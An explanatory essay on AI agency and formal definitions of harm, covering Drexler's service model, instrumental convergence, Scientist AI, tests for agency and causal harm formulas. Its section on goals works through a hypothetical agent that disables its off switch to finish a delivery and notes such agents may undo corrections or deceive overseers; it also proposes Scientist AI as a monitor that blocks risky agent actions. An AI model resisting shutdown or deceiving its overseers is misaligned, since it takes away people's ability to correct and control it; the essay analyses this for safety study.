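In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to automate nearly every task, but denies that this requires an agent with wide-ranging goals. In his model, highly capable AI comes as a collection of services, such as translating, designing parts and developing new services. Agents are one kind of product among many. Each task has limits. For example, a translation system's task ends once it has translated the sentence it receives, however intelligent the system is.

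Drexler's model improves on Karnofsky's proposal in one respect, because it does not require a person to approve every action. Its protection comes from limiting each task in scope and time. A service may act on its own as long as it has no reason to plan beyond the task.

He doesn't claim the model is always safe. He sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Some services would "please the people they harm", as addictive games already do. Somebody could give a learning system access to the internet and tell it to maximise the money in certain accounts. It might then bet on a share price falling and crash a power grid to bring the price down.

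Drexler also expected broad ability to come from many specialised components. A single language model can now translate, write code and hold conversations, so the way developers build the technology no longer keeps these services separate. Separation now depends on companies choosing to restrict what a model may do in each job.

### What goals would add

The argument that goals add a special danger rests on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), both of which Drexler discusses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, making a system more intelligent doesn't by itself make its goals kinder. The thesis doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely or that an AI will have a harmful one.

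The other idea, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give a system reasons to take some of the same steps:

1. An agent chooses its actions according to how likely they are to bring about some future result.
2. For many different results, the chance of success is higher if the agent keeps running, keeps its present goal, and gains abilities and resources.
3. If the agent can predict this and has ways to secure those things, plans that secure them will tend to score higher.
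4. It will choose such plans unless their costs, or something else in its goal, outweigh the advantage.
5. People may want the same resources or want to switch the agent off, and then its plans conflict with theirs.

Suppose an agent has to get a large order delivered by Friday. It has an 80 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that staff will switch it off first, which would mean failure. Its overall chance is therefore 0.9 × 80, or 72 per cent. If it spends time disabling the off switch, it is certain to keep running, but the lost time lowers its chance of success from 80 to 78 per cent. An agent that picks the likelier plan will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. If its designers take 10 points off any plan that interferes with the switch, that plan scores 68 and the agent leaves the switch alone. But the designers have to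 think of the penalty beforehand and set it high enough, which is the problem they had with the ranking program.

The ranking program does not plan around its overseers, so nothing in its calculations leads it to resist if staff replace it with a better one. An agent that does plan around them may undo their corrections, and may deceive them if deception raises its chance of success. The sceptic's narrower claim is therefore partly right. Goals aren't necessary for serious harm, but they could make a harmful system much harder to stop.

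Drexler points out that the argument applies only to some goals. If a task ends within a second, staff will almost never interrupt it, so disabling the off switch would waste effort. He also uses the orthogonality thesis against it. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a goal limited in scope and time. This is a good reason to give systems limited tasks, but it doesn't stop a developer from giving one an open-ended task.

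### The chess program

In *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, Jan Broersen objects to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and protect themselves. As Broersen understands Omohundro, even a chess program could become dangerous, because getting more computing power or torturing a grandmaster would help it win.

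Broersen first denies that a chess program has goals. Its designers want to win, and the program searches through possibilities that they have defined. He is willing to speak of its goals as a convenient way to describe the algorithm, but his main objection doesn't depend on the word. A chess program searches only among chess moves, even if a faster computer lets it look further ahead. Its objective has no meaning outside the game, so he considers it impossible by definition for the program to pursue that objective by acquiring hardware or hurting anyone.

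He anticipates the reply that an algorithm might have a wider range of options and says this begs the question. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, he writes, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

Broersen is right about chess programs, but in his drone example he concedes most of what Omohundro's argument requires. The reply would beg the question only if no real system had a wide range of options. An agent that writes commands for a computer can issue nearly any command a person can type, including ones that copy its files, use more processors or stop a program that monitors it. More computing power wouldn't give a chess program these options, but developers give them to agents on purpose. Experiments have to determine whether today's models use them to protect themselves.

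### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues agree that agency is the main source of the danger, and in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* they propose a powerful AI without it. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one should prevent most such dangers.

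The proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories that could explain a set of observations. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Scientist AI is still intelligent, but it can only report probabilities, and its designers try to keep it from having any goals. The theories and the data imply one correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the effects it would have.

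Forecasts can still influence what they predict. If Scientist AI's published forecast is that a candidate will probably win an election, some voters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. They would also use Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit.

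If the design worked, the system would have no incentive to disable an off switch, because it would have no future result to protect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would only approximate the correct probabilities, although they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. The system would therefore still make errors. A doctor could act on a confident wrong answer, and institutions relying on the same system could all make the same mistake.

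Misuse would remain too, and greater accuracy could make it worse. Bengio and colleagues mention that users might ask for help designing a biological weapon or writing propaganda for particular groups of voters. A user could also ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software do it, report the result and ask again. This would turn Scientist AI into an agent, just as a loop turns a planner into one. To prevent misuse, Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for risk, and they say that laws and treaties are also needed. But someone who stole the system could remove the check.

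Removing an AI's goals would mainly protect people from an AI that resists them, and would do much less to protect them from other people who use AI to cause harm.

### A test for agency that requires no mind

Developers who want to build a system without agency need a way to tell whether a system has it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent without mentioning consciousness or desire. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects, provided that it could learn of the change. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

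The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30.

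An experimenter changes the rules and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. Going left becomes the better choice if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the cheese stays on the right but the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction to the one it chooses. A mouse that switches direction in both cases passes the test. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter can make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

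Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that someone replaces the heater with a cooler. On a cold day the thermostat still switches the cooler on, which makes the room colder. The thermostat adapts to the weather, so it is goal-directed in the everyday sense. But by itself it is not an agent under this definition, because it doesn't adapt to a change in what its switch does. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

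A language model that has only learned to predict a fixed collection of text also fails the test. Its predictions had no effect on the text during training, so the training could not favour predictions for their consequences. Whether an engineer later connects the model to a printer or to a machine that sends payments, it continues the same input in the same way. Further training that rewards the model for the results of its actions would produce a different model if those actions had different results. Kenton and colleagues therefore count such a training process as an agent, but generally not the finished model, which no longer learns.

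A coding agent is a harder case. Suppose the command that normally runs a program's tests now deletes a temporary file instead. The agent runs the command, gets output showing that no tests ran, and looks for another way to run them. The language model inside it has not changed, but its later commands are different because the results of its actions are now part of its input. If the system is the frozen model, it fails the test, because its rule for turning input into output stays the same. If the system is the whole loop of model, commands and results over the course of a task, it adapts and passes. The whole loop is the relevant system for someone worried about what the agent will do to a computer.

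The test can also reveal influence that designers have overlooked. A recommender may push people toward extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. Earlier researchers had suggested preventing this by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from real users' past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. If people responded to recommendations differently, the model would change and so would the recommender's choices. The recommender would then still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

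### Does the word "goal" matter?

Critics such as Broersen, Fortnow and Lewis would still say that the goals belong to people, which may be right as a claim about minds. But instead of saying "the agent wants the tests to pass", we can say that the agent keeps changing its commands until the tests pass. On either description, we should expect it to look for a way around an obstacle, and an engineer would have to take the same precautions.

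The choice of words matters more for blame. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. For them, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of the good or evil, but responsible only if it has suitable mental states.

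A ranking program that retrains itself every night on new viewing figures could plausibly meet these conditions. Floridi and Sanders would then hold it accountable for harming the 10,000 viewers, which would justify modifying or deleting it, but they would hold people responsible. Their account also requires someone to set a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. Here, someone would have to decide whether a viewer who lost an evening's sleep counts as one of the 10,000 harmed.

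## Formal definitions of harm

Whether a viewer who lost an evening's sleep was harmed depends on the definition of harm, which lawmakers need as well as philosophers. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law refers to harm more than 25 times, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), and stakeholders told the Commission that it should define the word. Ben Bradley surveyed philosophers' definitions in 2012, found "a mess", and recommended replacing the notion of harm with less problematic ones. In 2022, two groups of researchers instead tried to define harm precisely using the mathematics of cause and effect.

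### Better off without it

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, an act or event harms someone if, on balance, she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. The account relies on the but-for test of causation, which lawyers also use. An act passes this test as the cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

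Applying the account requires a baseline, a situation to compare with what happened. The obvious baseline is a world in which nobody acted, but Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) allow other baselines in *Counterfactual harm*. One might compare a drug with a placebo, or a negligent doctor's actions with what doctors normally do.

They then turn the account into a formula. Suppose someone took action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome was *y*. The harm is:

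h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum (Σ) runs over every outcome *y*′ that the baseline action could have produced. The symbols mean the following:

- *a* is the action taken, and *ā* is the baseline action.
- *x* is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action cannot change, such as a patient's medical history.
- *y* is the actual outcome, and *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome the baseline action would have produced.
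- *U* is utility, a number for how well off the person is.
- *M* is a causal model. It consists of equations that determine the outcome from the action and some background facts, with a probability for each background fact.
- *P*(…) is the probability that the baseline action would have led to *y*′, given everything that did happen.
- max{0, …} is the person's loss compared with the baseline, or zero if she lost nothing. It prevents a possible gain from cancelling a possible loss.

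To find the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, one calculates *h* for each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

E[h | a, x; M] = Σ P(y | a, x; M) × h(a, x, y; M)

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

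The causal model contains three independent facts about each patient. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and the baseline is no treatment. The expected harm is therefore the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it.

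A patient who receives treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the recovery rate is 0.8. Everyone who dies would have died without treatment, so the expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 also has a recovery rate of 0.8, because only the allergic patients die. But half of them are robust and would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

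| Per 1,000 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Survive because of the treatment | – | 300 | 400 |
| Die because of the treatment | – | 0 | 100 |
| Die of the disease, or would have | 500 | 200 | 100 |

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the expected harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. A clinical trial would show the same recovery rates in all three cases, because doctors cannot both treat a patient and leave her untreated. Measuring this kind of harm therefore requires a causal model as well as outcome statistics.

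### Systems that maximise outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the gain in average utility over the baseline. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so a system that maximises average utility is indifferent between them. It would accept 100 more deaths from a treatment if the treatment also saved 100 more patients.

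They call an action strictly harmful if some other action does at least as well on average and has a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is available. Designers might try to steer the system away from treatment 2 by giving a death after it a worse score than a death after treatment 1. This works for the original patients but would fail in a new population where treatment 1 causes the fatal allergy and treatment 2 is harmless, while both still cure 80 per cent. Retraining on the new patients would not help, because a death after treatment 2 would still get the worse score.

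Their theorem extends this to any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including one learned from human feedback. If the person's welfare depends enough on the outcome and there are at least two alternatives to the baseline action, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the highest-scoring choice strictly harmful. A system can therefore do needless harm merely by maximising a sensible score. The theorem doesn't show that a change of this kind is likely, and designers who noticed one could rewrite the score.

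Their remedy is to maximise *U* − *λh*, where *λ* sets how much extra weight harm receives. With any *λ* above zero, treatment 1 scores higher. They applied this to a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using data from earlier trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day, and setting *λ* to 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the benefit by only 2 per cent.

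Penalising risk does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can rescale it, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variable returns never chooses the certain $10. Depending on the size of the penalty, it rescales or cancels her investment, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant with a large enough penalty for harm makes the $10 trade.

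The penalty for injuries in the video-ranking example resembles *λh*. But to apply it properly, the designers would need to know which injured viewers would not have been injured if the program had shown them the other video.

### A second cause

Bradley's best-known objection to the counterfactual account involves Batman, who drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died either way, so the but-for test implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone there.

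They deal with such cases by replacing but-for causation with actual causation, as Halpern had defined it in earlier work. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if removing the event would change the outcome while certain other facts stay as they were. Applied to Batman, the test goes like this:

1. Batman had a heart attack and died.
2. The cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. Keep that fact fixed.
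3. Remove the heart attack. Nothing kills him, so he lives.
4. The heart attack is therefore an actual cause of his death.

Richens and colleagues get the same kind of result by ignoring some of an action's effects. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, Richens and colleagues leave out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeler influence the verdict by choosing which effects to ignore.

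Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which a definition based on actual causation seems to count too much as harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to try to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer then counts as having harmed him, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

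### Failing to help, and the choice of baseline

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the plain counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

To separate the two, Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default level of welfare. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

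1. The outcome leaves the person below the default level.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is his welfare without them. Batman therefore did not harm him by not giving him the clubs. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by changing the baseline action. If Bob has already paid for his clubs, the baseline is that the shop assistant hands them over.

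Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which further requires that the alternative would not have led to something worse. In their example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the crash would have. If its only options were the fence and the crash, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle whether Bob is right, but it shows that the dispute is about which options the car had.

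A default level and a baseline action can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues say the natural baseline action is to follow the guidelines, as the doctor did, so under the formula there would be no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a baseline need not be the proper action, and that here one should compare the drug with no treatment.

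They in turn object to the default level. Suppose a thief takes money from Bob and a kind colleague replaces it. Bob ends up at his default level, so the theft does not count as harm unless one raises the default above what he started with. They also point out that even treatment 1 counts as harmful under a later, quantitative version of the definition, because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. In their model, these patients are resistant to treatment 1, not robust and not allergic, and they make up 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of all patients. They would say that treatment 1 failed to help these patients, who would also have died untreated.

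Anyone who reports that an AI system harmed somebody should say what they are comparing the outcome with. It can be reasonable to ask whether the person is worse off than with no software, or worse off than with the best available software, and the two questions can have opposite answers.

### Neither a body nor an intention

Neither definition refers to a body. The cause can be anything a variable in the model represents, and only the person harmed needs a level of welfare.

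Neither definition requires the cause to choose or intend anything. Richens and colleagues mostly discuss agents that select actions, but say that their formula also covers natural events and that an agent may know nothing about the person's preferences. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the heart attack itself harms Batman. In an example from *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), a court may ask whether a suspect meant to hurt someone and, separately, whether the suspect or an accidental fire did the damage. A sceptic could require intent in either definition, but would then have to deny that heart attacks harm people.

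Motives can still influence which comparison people make. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. In another case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. The same equations describe both cases, but Richens and colleagues conclude that the theft harmed Bob and the shooting did not. For the shooting, they count the effect on Eve because Alice fired to prevent the torture. If a chatbot has no reasons, people must find some other basis for deciding which of its effects to count.

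### A chatbot and a heart attack

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which medical experts rated a considerable portion of chatbots' medical advice as potentially harmful. These ratings don't show that any patient was harmed. Showing that would require a comparison like the one in the following invented case.

A woman wakes with chest pain and asks a chatbot whether she needs an ambulance. It answers that she probably has heartburn and can wait until morning. She is having a heart attack. She waits, and survives with permanent heart damage. Let full recovery have a utility of 1, permanent damage 0.6 and death 0, and suppose that an ambulance would have led to a full recovery. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the harm depends on the baseline:

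- **No answer.** Suppose that without the chatbot she had a 70 per cent chance of calling an ambulance and a 30 per cent chance of going back to sleep and suffering the same damage. The harm is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.28.
- **A correct answer.** If she would certainly have followed it, the harm is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- **The chatbot's usual answer.** If it always gives this wrong answer, the harm is 0, which is a good reason not to use this baseline.

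Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, we might set the default level at full recovery, which puts her below it. If she would have called an ambulance without the chatbot, its answer caused the damage and harmed her. If she would have gone back to sleep, the answer made no difference compared with silence. It still harmed her if the causal model includes a correct answer as an alternative, since that would have led to a full recovery.

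Now suppose that she would have called an ambulance if left to herself. But if the chatbot had not answered, her husband would have told her to wait, and she would have waited. Under the but-for test, the chatbot did not harm her, because she would have waited even without its answer. Under actual causation, we hold fixed the fact that her husband said nothing and remove the chatbot's answer. She then calls an ambulance and recovers, so the chatbot harmed her.

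Suppose instead that the chatbot had declined to give medical advice, and she had gone back to sleep, as she would have done without it. Compared with no answer, the harm is zero. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the harm depends on what she could expect. That default might be full recovery if she was paying for a medical service, and a worse outcome if she had asked a recipe app.

Software that advises experts can do harm even while improving their average results. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) defines harm as a case that an expert would have got right alone but gets wrong with the software. If a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly alone and 90 with the software, it may have corrected 15 mistakes and caused 5 new ones. The totals alone don't show those 5 harms. The paper's method searches for software settings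 that keep average harm below a limit the user chooses.

### Predicting harm from observed behaviour

Developers also want to know what a system will do in circumstances they have not tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much of this can be predicted from the system's past behaviour. They assume that the system behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best action according to that model, but they make no claim about how it works inside. They also assume that this model is accurate about the effects of the system's decisions in the setting where people have observed it.

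In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed population, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Developers want to use the system for patients who take another drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match the observations exactly. In one, A helps 20 per cent of the new patients and B helps 80 per cent. In the other, A helps 80 per cent and B helps 40 per cent. The system could be using either model, so the developers cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

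Among the 40 per cent of patients who already had that blood pressure, B helped all and A helped half, so this group adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage across the whole population. The other 60 per cent could raise or lower that advantage by up to 0.6, because the observations don't show how they would respond once the drug changed their blood pressure. B's overall advantage could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Developers could rule out a treatment only if the whole range were above or below zero.

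The range narrows if the new condition was common in the observed setting, or if developers have tested the system in several settings. But if the system learns only that something will change, not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The same is true if the goal it pursues has no known connection with the one developers measure.

These results concern decisions. If developers can't rule out a decision in a new setting, they can't rule out the harm it would do there. A further theorem concerns harm directly, but only the system's estimate of it in the setting already observed. Suppose developers know only the recovery rates from Richens and colleagues' example, 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with either treatment. By the paper's definition of harm, the system's estimate for either treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. (The paper's printed inequality gives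 a different range because it bounds the chance of recovering both with and without treatment.) An estimate of 0 means the treatment would kill nobody who would have lived without it, and 0.2 means it would kill 200 such people for every 1,000 patients treated. The system might choose the treatment equally often with either estimate.

These limits apply when behaviour is the only evidence. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing more about the causal structure narrows the range of possible decisions, and studying a system's internal workings might also help. Their results apply most directly to systems that pursue an outcome consistently. They also cover systems that do so only approximately, but the range is then usually wider.

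### Whose welfare, and on what scale

Both definitions need a utility function but don't provide one. Sawant and Stensrud use an invented example about tuberculosis to show how much the choice of function matters. They rank six outcomes from death to a cure without side effects, then compare three options using two utility scales. Both scales run from 0 to 10 and keep that order, but they space the outcomes differently. For example, one gives latent tuberculosis (an infection that has not become active) 5 points and the other gives it 8.

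| Option | Outcomes | Average on one scale | Average on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 have latent tuberculosis | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics are the best option on one scale and the worst on the other. Two doctors could agree on every medical fact and on how the outcomes rank, and still disagree about whether the antibiotics do more harm than good.

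Counting how many people each option leaves worse off might avoid the need to choose a scale, but Sawant and Stensrud show that such comparisons can go in a circle. In their example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. This does not refute Richens and colleagues' formula, which weighs the size of each loss and, with a fixed baseline, gives each option a single score. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility. Their definition prevents circles once people agree on a scale, but it also implies that treatment 2 harms nobody, because it raises the survival rate from 50 to 80 per cent.

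Someone also has to decide whose welfare to measure. If a chatbot helps a fraudster write a convincing fake invoice, the formula counts that help as a benefit when *U* is the fraudster's utility and as a harm when *U* is the victim's. Even with one victim, people may disagree about who should judge her welfare. Beckers and colleagues mention a parent who refuses a child ice cream, where using the child's utility function gives a different answer from using the parent's.

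When an event affects many people, someone must also decide how to combine their losses. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding them up is not always appropriate. A ranking program that makes 10,000 viewers lose a night's sleep might then do more or less harm than one that leads to a single death, depending on how people weigh many small losses against a large one.

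## Which harms safety research should address

Researchers cannot work on every harm at once, so they have to decide, for example, how much effort to put into preventing 10,000 sleepless nights compared with preventing one death. They also disagree about whether smaller harms such as lost sleep belong to AI safety.

### The broad view

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety research as work that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as work on AI that escapes human control. The definition excludes a good deal of ethical research, such as work on who may legitimately use AI to exercise power, or on justice for people AI has already harmed.

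They argue that a definition of the field should explain what existing safety research has in common and help reduce harm. On the first point, they note that most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models, and that the methods rarely depend on the kind of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

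Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent, and the other considers only catastrophes from future systems. The second community automatically passes over useful projects that address other harms, and it leaves some experts out of policy discussions. Companies could also advertise their concern about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for their present products. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the first community would still prioritize catastrophe research if that research reduced harm the most, though they suspect it would not.

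This comparison assumes that the first community can estimate how much harm each project would prevent. If it can, considering more projects can only help. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that work on existing systems is easier to assess. Reviewers who favour results they can check may therefore undervalue work on systems not yet built. A separate field would protect that work, as an earmarked budget does.

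In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) favour a broad field for more practical reasons. If people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, researchers with other motives may stay away, the public may misunderstand what the field does, and people who doubt forecasts of extinction may oppose safety measures in general. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its input. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI would let people correct it.

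The search method partly explains this result. The search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in many papers on noisy data. The search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums where some communities discuss AI safety. A count of published papers also can't show what researchers should work on next.

### The narrow view

On the narrow view, safety research should address only or mainly catastrophic or irreversible harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote several people who lean this way. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, fears that AIs more capable than people will pursue conflicting goals, and that humanity will lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) expects an AI whose objectives don't fully match people's to have incentives that conflict with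 them catastrophically, and wants researchers to start on the problem early. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take a milder position, asking for an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks without excluding others.

Much of the argument depends on whether a harm is permanent. A bank that unfairly refused loans can change its software and compensate the applicants. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so researchers would have to find the fault beforehand. Geoffrey Hinton made this distinction in an interview cited in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). He said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on biased AI, because hers are not "existentially serious".

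### Six criteria and five cases

Researchers could choose between harms by asking how severe a harm is, how many it affects, whether anyone can reverse it, how much the AI contributed, whether the victims consented to the risk, and whether others neglect it. The table applies these criteria to five invented cases:

- A patient dies after following a chatbot's advice.
- Lending software refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnic background.
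- An agent deletes a laboratory's research data.
- Over 20 years, people who leave most of their writing and calculation to AI lose the ability to do either well.
- An AI system suffers, supposing that it can.

| | Death | Loan refusal | Lost data | Loss of skill | AI suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extreme | Moderate | Slight to ruinous | Small for each person | Unknown |
| Number affected | One | One, or everyone like her | One laboratory | Millions | Possibly every running copy |
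| Reversible? | No | Usually, if someone finds the error | Only with a backup | While some people can still teach the skill | It can end, but nobody can undo it |
| AI's contribution | Shared with the patient | Large if nobody reviews refusals | Large | Shared with schools and employers | The AI is the victim |
| Consent | To using the chatbot, not to the error | None | To the agent's access | Partial | None |
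| Neglected by others? | No, doctors and courts deal with it | No, regulators deal with it | No, backups are routine | Largely | Almost entirely |

The entries are judgments, and some depend on whether one counts only the person already harmed or everyone the same fault could harm. The chatbot killed one patient, but if it gives everyone the same wrong answer, the fault may endanger thousands. The lending software will likewise refuse other applicants with the same background.

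In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) attribute harm to an AI system if it would not have happened without the system (the but-for test), or if the system would have avoided it by behaving differently. They wrote their framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They don't count a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the model in a self-driving Uber was slow to recognise her. Read literally, though, their test would even count harm that a chatbot would have prevented by giving medical advice it declined to give.

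Some experimental evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, reports that MIT researchers found lower brain engagement in people who wrote with a language model, and that these people did worse once they lost the tool. An experiment on individual writers can't show the effect on a whole population over 20 years. Some lost skills also matter little. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a loss of skill as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Losing the ability to check a claim would meet this test, though forgetting how to do long division rarely would.

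Whether AI suffering belongs among these harms depends first on whether AI systems can suffer, and nobody has established that any present system can. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss AI suffering, but their definition covers harms from an AI's development, so it would include any suffering caused by training. Hoffmann and Frase list people, companies, products and the natural environment among the things that AI commonly harms. An AI system could count as a damaged product on that list, but only its owner's loss would be recorded, not the harm to the system itself.

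The broad view includes all five cases, though the last counts only if AI systems can suffer. The narrow view excludes the death, the refused loan and the lost data unless they are signs of a much larger danger. It might include the loss of skill if people became permanently unable to manage without AI, and AI suffering if developers ran enormous numbers of suffering copies.

### A million deaths or ten million small losses

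Suppose a funder has to compare two threats. One has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. The other is certain to slightly harm ten million people.

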